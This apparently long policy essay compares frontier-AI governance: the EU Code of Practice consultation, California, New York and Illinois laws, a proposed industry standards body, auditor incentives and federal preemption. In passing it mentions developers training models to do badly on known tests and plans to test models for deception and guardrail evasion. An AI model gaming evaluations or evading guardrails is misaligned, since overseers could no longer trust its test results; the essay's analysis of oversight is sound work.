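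Alder's testers find that the model gets into 40% of the networks, so Alder restricts it. Birch's staff run the puzzles in an afternoon. Their version gets a low score because it refuses many of the questions, and Birch releases it to everyone. Both companies have written and published a framework, assessed the risk and taken measures to reduce it. They could also guard their weights equally well, protect whistleblowers and report every incident on time. But anyone who gets around the refusals of Birch's model has a tool that Alder considered too dangerous to sell openly.

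Both companies would have complied with California's framework duty. The EU Code would be harder for Birch to meet, because Birch would have to involve outside evaluators and defend its reasoning to the AI Office. Each company would still begin by setting its own limits under the Code.

Real companies differ in similar ways, as the gap between the best and worst safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored suggests. The 2025 AI Safety Index, quoted by CSIS and published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, also shows differences. Only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

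Companies also disagree about who should decide that a model is too dangerous. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares public statements from five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a release. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main testing body but does not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Microsoft said in 2023 that a regulator should license models. Meta rejects review before release and warns that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Meta's policy statement does not mention external audits, although the company agreed to one in the accord.

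Defenders of the baseline can reply that agreement on the form of the rules has to come before agreement on how much safety to require. Until companies publish comparable documents, nobody can tell that Birch's tests are worse than Alder's. Ziosi et al. support SB 53 largely for this reason, but they also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the government learns about serious incidents. A government that set a strict limit today might also choose the wrong one. CSIS cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards and that the effectiveness of many protections is uncertain.

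The reply is persuasive about the order in which rules have to develop, but it doesn't show that stricter rules will follow. The lock-in effect that CSIS describes could keep standards low, because a legislature that copies a successful law also copies its gaps. New York replaced a stricter act with one closer to California's, the opposite of what we would expect from the reply if rules tended to get stricter.

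Illinois's law fits the reply better, because its compulsory audit builds on California's duty to have a written framework, without which an auditor would have little to check. But Alder and Birch could both pass that audit. An auditor would need a test and a limit that applied to both companies to establish that Birch's model was too dangerous to release, and none of the nine texts supplies them.

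## What open consultation adds

Companies, officials, researchers and campaigners disagree about which test and limit should decide whether a model like Birch's is too dangerous to release. In an open consultation, they argue their case to a drafter, who publishes a proposed text, reads the objections and publishes a revised one. Processes like this produced the EU's Code of Practice, the expert report behind SB 53, and much of the guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

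### How many views become one text

A full consultation has six steps:

1. The drafter asks for input, usually through specific questions.
2. The drafter publishes a draft.
3. People comment, and the drafter publishes their comments.
4. The drafter revises the text.
5. The drafter explains which objections led to changes and why others did not.
6. The drafter sets a date for reviewing the text.

A drafter weighs the reasons for each position, not the number of people who hold it. If forty companies want to delete a clause and five researchers want to keep it, the drafter may find a condition or an exemption that addresses most of their reasons. Outsiders therefore need the drafter to explain the decision. Otherwise, they can see that a clause was removed but not who wanted it removed or why.

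How open a consultation is depends on who may take part, whether outsiders can read the drafts and comments, and whether the drafter explains the changes. When American agencies make binding rules, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires them to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Code of Practice, the California report and NIST's guidance are not rules of that kind, so nobody could have sued their drafters for ignoring a comment.

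### The EU Code of Practice

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to join the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening session that September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a written consultation drew more than 430 responses. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and led four working groups.

They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. After each one, participants could speak in working-group meetings and comment in writing. According to the AI Office's closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the process included more than 1,400 participants, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses. That is about 530 responses per draft, so many participants probably followed the process without writing anything.

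The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows open consultation at its best, because the experts added notes explaining what they had changed and why. For example, commenters had asked for more concrete protections, so the experts named a security level for model weights, designed to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders, and said they expected feedback on it too.

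The same draft proposed dozens of numerical indicators. Under one of them, larger companies would have spent 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, looking for dangers nobody had thought to test for. The third draft dropped the indicators, which techUK (2025), a British industry body, identified as a major change. Dropping them made the Code shorter but made it harder to measure a company against it.

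The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and without a fourth public draft. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute removals and weaker provisions on risk. The last four months of drafting were much harder to follow than the first eight, whether or not they were right about the content.

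Signing the Code has a limited legal effect. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. But Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

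Twenty-six companies had signed by 1 August 2025, and the Commission now lists 28. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. The total is a poor measure of frontier safety, because that chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The Commission has since used the same method for a code on labelling AI-generated content. It took comments on a second draft until 30 March 2026, before a third and final version (European Commission, 2026).

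### The California report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to advise him on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published a draft report with an online feedback form on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 24 expert reviewers of its draft and over 60 outside submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. In a state of 39 million people, just over 60 submissions amount to a consultation of experts, though the Governor of California (2025) described the process as "robust public participation". The report summarises the comments by topic without naming who made them. Some respondents published their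 own comments, including the AI Alliance in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

Several changes in the final report correspond to the comments. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged serious flaws in them, though some thought them necessary anyway, and the final report argues more strongly against relying on training compute alone. It also mentions whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and puts more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that officials are not overwhelmed with reports. The group kept its own view on many other criticisms, which it printed but did not answer one by one.

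SB 53 took its general approach from this report, including its emphasis on incident reporting. The report is also the source of the phrase "trust but verify", which Ziosi and others use for the law's combination of company disclosure and government checking. Whistleblower protection was already in Wiener's bill before the draft report appeared, so the report can only have reinforced it.

The legislature departed from Bommasani and colleagues on several details. They advised against thresholds based on company size, since small companies can build influential and risky models, but SB 53 has a revenue test. They also discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, but the late amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections. SB 53 also lacks the legal "safe harbour" they wanted for independent researchers, who risk being banned from a company's services or sued for probing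 its models.

### NIST's public drafts

NIST's best-known AI document, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is voluntary guidance, ordered by Congress, for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and drafts in March and August 2022, and released the final version in January 2023. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations and published them on its website. Neither the AI Office nor the California group systematically published the comments it received.

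The March draft of NIST's framework sorted the qualities of a trustworthy AI system into three classes: technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. NIST later replaced these with a single list, which has seven items in the final version, including safety, security and privacy. The framework commits NIST to a formal review with public input by 2028.

NIST used the same process for its guidance on the misuse of very capable models, which is closer to the subject of the state laws. The first draft came out in July 2024. The second, in January 2025, added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

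A new government can seek to change a text even after careful consultation. In July 2025, well before the review date, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### What happened to mandatory outside evaluation

The duty to bring in outside evaluators divided commenters on the Code more than most other provisions did. The first draft included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" but did not define "sufficient". Next to the clause, the experts asked participants, among other things, when outside testing might be counterproductive and who would count as a suitable evaluator.

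Some participants wanted a stricter duty, and others wanted it to be purely voluntary. Developers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and feared that the clause would become a "de facto pre-approval regime". In the second draft, the experts kept the duty but limited it to companies that could not show that their model added no risk beyond models already on the European market, or that lacked the expertise to assess a risk themselves. A company that searched in good faith but found no qualified evaluator could test the model internally and explain why.

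The draft addressed the fear of pre-approval separately. The company would submit the outside results only when it released the model, and could disagree with them in writing. Because everyone had asked who was qualified, the draft also listed criteria, including technical skill, secure handling of information and independence from the developer.

The argument continued over the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that this version made it harder for companies to exempt themselves but thought other safeguards had become weaker. Industry groups called the assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

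The most detailed case against the duty is in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. It argues that outside assessment should be encouraged, not required, because the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It also argues that, with few experts and no agreed standards, compulsory assessments would use up limited safety resources for little clear benefit.

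Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, reply that the EU already requires independent checks on syringes and boilers. They also argue that requiring outside assessment would help to end the shortage of evaluators, because new firms will enter the market only if they can count on demand. They proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed.

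The final Code is closer to Soder and Oueslati's position. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the duty, with exemptions only for "similarly safe" models and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks. That match doesn't prove that Soder and Oueslati's paper caused the wording. But the Code did not adopt the industry paper's position on this point, and it also kept large-scale manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory must consider, despite the industry paper's request to remove it.

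Comments therefore changed the European provision considerably. Developers won exemptions and the right to disagree, while supporters of outside evaluation kept it as a requirement.

In California, the expert report called third-party assessment "essential", although it took no position on any bill. According to CSIS, SB 53 did not require such assessment at first. Lawmakers added a requirement in July 2025, a month after the final report, and removed it before the bill reached Newsom. CSIS connects the removal to industry opposition. Anyone can compare the versions of the bill, but lawmakers did not have to explain in writing why they removed the requirement, or why an exemption like the European one would not have met the objections. Late bargaining is the most likely explanation, though an outsider cannot rule out others.

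The July clause would not have given the experts exactly what they wanted, because it required developers to retain an evaluator. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish contractors, whom a developer pays, from genuine third parties, who have no commercial tie to the developer.

The companies have since changed their positions. Pielemeier and colleagues found in November 2026 that OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits. Google supports annual audits by established firms, and Anthropic wants assessors assigned to companies at random. If California had used an exemption like Europe's in 2025, it might already have a year's experience of what such evaluations can find.

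### Rules made behind closed doors

New York's RAISE Act began as a public bill. After the legislature passed it, Governor Hochul negotiated a replacement with its two sponsors, as Phillips-Robins and Singer describe. The public could respond to the original bill but had no comparable chance to respond to the negotiated terms. The White House accord appeared as a finished two-page text. The federal testing framework is even less open, because the government negotiated it with developers and withheld it even after it was complete.

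| Text | Who could take part | Public drafts | Comments published | Reasons for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | About 1,000 registered participants at first, later over 1,400 | Three | Only by some of the people who sent them | Detailed in the second draft |
| California report | Anyone, through an online form | One | Only by some of the people who sent them | Summarised by topic |
| NIST framework | Anyone | Two, after a concept paper | Yes | In general terms |
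| RAISE Act rewrite | The governor and the bill's sponsors | None for comment | None | Brief signing memorandum |
| White House accord | The White House and six companies | None known | None | None |
| Federal testing framework | Federal agencies and developers | None | None | None; final text withheld |

Closed talks can still produce demanding rules. All six signatories of the accord must hire an outside auditor, and Illinois passed the strictest audit requirement of any state through ordinary lawmaking, without a consultation like Europe's. But the accord lacks the kind of detail that was added to the Code in response to objections. The accord's four layers don't define a qualified auditor or cover what happens if a company cannot find one. The signatories will have to settle such questions themselves, and others may not know what they decided.

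Secrecy is sometimes justified. If the government published the exact hacking tests that decide whether a model needs review, a developer could train its model to do badly on them. That risk doesn't justify secrecy about the procedure around the tests, such as how a company can challenge a result.

### Who gets heard

Research on American rulemaking gives good reason to doubt that open consultation gives everyone equal influence. Yackee and Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied about 1,700 comments on 40 federal rules. Businesses sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. The larger business's share, the more the final rule tended to move in the direction business wanted. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect useful information in the comments, because companies often know best what a rule would cost or whether it would work.

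Outside groups can also influence a rule before there is a draft. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution. They found that before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had far more contact with it than public interest groups did. The agency had often made the main choices by the time others could comment.

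The Code's drafting had a similar imbalance. Developers met the experts in a separate workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and had further workshops in later rounds. The experts planned extra workshops for civil society only after the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission justified this on the grounds that developers are the Code's main addressees. That is reasonable, since the Code would be useless if they could not follow it, but the people whom a model might harm also have an interest in it.

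European evidence is more mixed. Klüver, in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), studied 56 Commission proposals and found no systematic advantage for business over citizens' groups. Success depended on a whole coalition's combined information, public support and economic weight. This fits the dispute over outside evaluation, where prominent scientists backed the campaigners and developers did not get their way. Campaigners did worse on other points. CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, objected that the third draft greatly reduced what companies had to disclose. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized the draft for leaving discrimination and privacy off the main list of risks. The final Code still does not include them among its four named risks, but it requires companies to look for risks to fundamental rights.

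The choice of drafters may matter more than any comment. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair in the Code's governance group, also reviewed the California draft. Anka Reuel, another vice-chair in that group, helped write the California report. They brought rare expertise, but their overlapping roles made the two consultations less independent than they appear from their separate lists of participants.

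Time is another barrier. The second draft of the Code came out on 19 December, and the working groups met to discuss it in the week of 13 January. A large company could give a long technical text to its lawyers over the holidays, while a charity with one policy officer might have had to skip it. Longer deadlines would help small groups but lengthen a process that is already slow for this technology. The Code took over eleven months and NIST's framework took eighteen. ChatGPT came out two months before NIST finished, and the agency needed another year and a half to publish a supplement on generative AI. A government would need a faster tool against a model that can already break into hospital computer systems, and could consult afterwards on whether to keep that tool.

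CSIS calls voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the making of all these rules. International observers could attend the Code's sessions, but users in Lagos or Dhaka had no government negotiating for them and no sizeable company or campaign group present. The Code's thousand participants could not make up for this, because the AI Office chose them from those who had answered its call.

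## Who writes the detailed standards and who checks them

Because the state laws let each developer choose its own tests and limits, someone still has to write common ones, and an outside party has to check the developer's work. Existing international standards don't meet this need. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that they are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly for it.

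Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to take on much of this work.

### Where the Standards Authority came from

The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US standards body that would get most of its money from industry and work like this:

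1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer shares the model for review up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, for deception, and for attempts to get round safety guardrails.
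4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Benchmarks would catch a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But someone has to run them first, and if the developer has already published the weights, a bad score comes too late. Hassabis also wants the body to build tests that developers have never seen, so that they can't train a model to do well on them, a requirement that Birch's public hacking puzzles would not meet.

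Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the proposed AI watchdog's board, and hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026).

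That version stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

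OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

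### What it would do

According to 李, the Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. If the Authority defined a "severe" cyber risk as a particular score on a particular test, for example, state law would require a company that adopted the definition in its published framework to follow it.

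The working group has not settled the Authority's membership rules, whether it should run its own tests, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members think has too few resources. The Authority might mainly examine its founding companies at first, because the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. The standards could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough.

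The list of possible scientific advisers includes Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers may not have contacted everyone on the list, but his inclusion illustrates how hard it is to find experts without ties to a developer or a regulator.

### The comparison with FINRA

The model for this arrangement is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, writes and enforces rules, and licenses people to work in the industry. Calling this "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, because federal law gives FINRA much of its power.

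| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law makes nearly every broker that deals with the public join | No law makes anyone join |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Undecided; Hassabis wants an independent majority |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Federal oversight | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | None |

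In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information. Robinhood could not leave FINRA and keep operating, because a broker must be a member to do business with the public. An AI developer that objected to a finding by the Standards Authority could leave and suffer only damage to its reputation. The Authority could write fines into its membership contracts, but a member that expected a large fine would have a strong incentive to leave.

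Federal oversight also makes FINRA's power lawful. American courts let a private body help govern an industry only if a public agency supervises that body. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA was probably acting unconstitutionally when it tried to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Compulsory testing, the last step of Hassabis's plan, would therefore need a law from Congress and an agency to supervise the tester.

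FINRA's record suggests that a regulator with all these powers may still be lenient. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who thinks some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA can also label risky firms "restricted". In the first year it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

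### Other candidates

**Government.** Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a public agency that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would not depend on the companies for money, and voters could hold officials responsible for it. But it would need expert staff and some stability, and CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned from the post in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Ruling out people from the leading laboratories will make it hard to find staff who know how to test their models.

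Google has proposed a compromise, a body called FARO that industry would fund and the government would supervise. Pielemeier and colleagues note that the yearly audits Google supports would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process.

Lawmakers in Virginia and Connecticut have considered using independent verification organisations. In the basic model, the state sets the outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to write the detailed tests and check developers against them. Each developer chooses and pays its verifier. California's SB 813, which failed in 2025, would have given developers some protection from injury claims in return for verification.

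Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They expected competing verifiers to keep up with the technology better than a legislature could. But developers might shop around for the most lenient one. The state is supposed to prevent this by watching results and withdrawing verifiers' licences. That could work for common harms such as car crashes, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could have a perfect record for years.

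**Illinois's compulsory audits** do only the checking, since the developer goes on writing the standard.

**The Open Secure AI Alliance** is often presented as a rival to the three companies' plan. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that it grew from about two dozen members at its launch on 27 July to more than 120 by 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of its guidelines, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced them as a request for comments. Techzine reports that Nvidia later stepped back so that no single vendor would steer the alliance, which the Linux Foundation now hosts.

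Under SAFE, an organisation could confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would warn those affected, look for safety controls that keep failing and recommend improvements. Anyone can comment on the draft on GitHub, which makes SAFE more open than the Standards Authority has been so far. But SAFE would not cover how to assess a model before release or which results should block its release. The two plans compete for influence more than they overlap in content, and a developer could sensibly follow both.

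OpenAI also supports Appia, a project that could supply part of the missing detail. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into open specifications that outsiders can check.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor visits Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers whose models could break into hospital computers. Alder restricted its model after six weeks of outside testing, while Birch tested its model on some puzzles in an afternoon and released it to everyone.

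The auditor first needs access. To judge the models themselves, it would want versions without safeguards, the test records and time with the staff who ran the tests. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that outside evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A company may not invite back an evaluator who annoys it. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Amodei has proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access", which would make it much harder for companies to show them only what looks good.

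The **criteria** for an audit could be whether the company did what it promised, whether its safeguards work, or whether the model is safe enough to release. An auditor can judge the first using only the company's framework, but judging the third requires a safety limit that applies to every company, and nobody has written one.

The auditor then gathers evidence by reading logs, interviewing employees, sampling decisions and perhaps repeating some tests. Repeating Birch's puzzles would show that Birch had reported its score honestly, but would reveal little about hospital networks. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a result can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They would rather certify a company's ongoing monitoring than a single score.

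Without a common limit, an auditor can base its finding only on whether each company kept its own promises. Birch promised very little and did it all, so it gets a clean report. If Alder's testers stopped after five weeks instead of six, the auditor may have to record a deviation, and Alder could get the worse report despite being more careful.

Outside checks need to be backed by a **remedy**. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants a duty to fix what they find and a way to tell the relevant outsiders about a failed check. The Illinois attorney general could sue Alder over its missing week, but has no obvious case against Birch for a weak promise.

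Publication is the last step and the hardest to get right, because a full report on how a model breaks into hospitals would help criminals, while customers would learn nothing from a one-line pass. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a public rating, a confidential report for the company and a classified version of the most dangerous details. They add that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for foreign spies. Under the White House accord, no public authority gets the reports, an omission that Görgen (2026) criticises in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

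### When the audited company pays

Credit-rating agencies are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Banks that created mortgage securities hired the agencies that graded them, so an agency that gave low grades risked losing a bank's business to a competitor. The agencies gave top grades to securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

More competition among those who do the checking can make their assessments less reliable. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third large agency in a market that two others had dominated. Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. This suggests a risk for any system in which developers choose among competing verifiers.

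An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a better arrangement. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the rules for some factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and sending other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

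This is good evidence for Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random. The accord's signatories, by contrast, are to hire their own auditors by the end of December, before the Standards Authority has accredited anyone.

In Gujarat, however, the law set a pollution limit, and a second inspector could check the readings by putting an instrument in the same chimney. AI has no equivalent, so even an honest, randomly assigned auditor would have no common limit to apply to Birch. Fixing the payment problem without fixing the criteria would produce more truthful reports about whether companies had kept their own promises.

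Nguyen and colleagues would therefore fund the two jobs separately. AI companies would pay nothing towards defining "safe", but would pay for shared testing equipment. They would also commit to funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Institutions with a public-interest record would run the tests. The proposal is sensible, but someone else would have to pay for the standards. If the government pays, the work depends on its budget and politics, and if a foundation pays, critics will ask about its views on AI.

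### "A cartel by any other name"

Hassabis defends industry funding because large-scale testing needs a great deal of computing power and some of the best-paid technical people in the world, and the companies can afford both. He thinks a specialised body could revise its tests every quarter, far faster than a legislature could amend a statute. The idea also has support from people who dislike regulation. According to Kahn, David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

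Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but told Kahn that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a similar view of the companies' offer. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

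Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes the plan outright. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls the large laboratories' plan "a cartel by any other name". He compares it with the SEC's decision in 1975 to recognise three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others might qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. (The SEC had recognised a few others, but they merged into the original group.)

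Gomez has an interest here, since Cohere competes with all three companies and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. He could still be right about who should write the rules. His example supports his worry about closed membership, but Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that opening the market would not by itself have produced honest ratings.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that open source let everyone see, improve and secure the software they rely on, and that AI should be open too. Developers of open models fear that a standard could prevent this without mentioning open models. For instance, Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical flaws after release. OpenAI can do that by updating its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights cannot change the copies on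 other people's computers. If the Standards Authority made such fixes a condition of passing, hardly any open model could pass.

A stricter rule for open models might still be justified, because a published model can't be withdrawn if it proves able to break into hospital computer systems. That depends on whether the rule is based on a measured danger or merely on how the founders run their businesses. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board, which would help only if they had enough votes to affect its decisions.

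American competition law offers excluded developers some protection. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of the private association that writes the national electrical code, and narrowly voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to the steel group's actions. An open-model developer could try a similar claim against members of the Standards Authority. But Gomez says the large laboratories are asking to bend competition rules, and an exemption broad enough to let them agree on safety standards might also block that claim.

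## When a federal rule can satisfy or replace a state law

A developer that follows an industry standard must still obey the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A federal rule could change that in two ways. Under an equivalence clause, the state accepts compliance with the federal rule in place of compliance with its own. Under preemption, federal law displaces the state's rule whether or not the state agrees. All three states have equivalence clauses, but so far there are almost no federal rules to which they could apply. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of preemption and, more recently, several bills without it. None of these proposals has become law.

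### How the equivalence clauses work

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds the same basic steps in all three laws:

1. A state agency recognises a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal rule files a declaration with the state.
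3. From then on, complying with the federal rule counts as complying with the matching state duty.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it violates state law.

California and New York let a federal rule satisfy state law only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and outside audits. In February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer read New York's clause as covering the state's transparency standard generally, but Morrison Foerster's narrower reading is later and more specific.

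Federal guidance is normally optional, but under the fourth step, a developer that declares it will follow a recognised guidance document has to do so, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A federal agency with no enforcement powers over AI companies could therefore write a reporting standard that California enforces.

The states also decide which federal rules qualify, and no developer can make them recognise one. California's act goes further by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to withdraw recognition if a federal rule stops being equivalent.

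### A worked example: the five-day rule

Suppose CAISI publishes guidance in which it asks developers to report critical safety incidents to it within five days. California allows 15 days, so its Office of Emergency Services recognises the guidance as stricter. New York allows only 72 hours, so its office would find it hard to treat five days as equivalent.

Alder, the more careful of the two imaginary developers, files a declaration in California. In March it has a reportable incident and tells CAISI about it on the fourth day. California treats that as compliance, so Alder doesn't need to send the state a separate report. But Alder still had to report to New York within 72 hours, and it missed that deadline.

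If Alder had instead told CAISI on the ninth day, it would have broken California law, even though California's own deadline was still six days away. By choosing the federal rule, Alder gave up California's longer deadline. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against filing the declaration unless the federal rule was easier to follow in some other way, such as a simpler form.

Illinois's clause could save a company more money because a yearly audit costs far more than an incident report. If Congress required a similar audit, Illinois could accept it, and developers would not need to hire a second auditor.

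### Whether any state has recognised a federal rule

No state appears to have recognised a federal rule under these clauses. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster named no recognised rule and described the clauses' benefits as still to come. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

California also had very little to recognise. The White House accord is not a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and the secret framework for early access to models covers testing, not incident reports. The most likely candidate is the incident-reporting system that the White House task force is building. If the administration published it as guidance with a short enough reporting deadline, California could recognise it without waiting for Congress.

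### Why the president cannot preempt state law alone

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. A federal regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The Supreme Court applied that rule to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1986, in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to bar states from passing their own net-neutrality rules, because the agency had disclaimed the authority it needed to do so.

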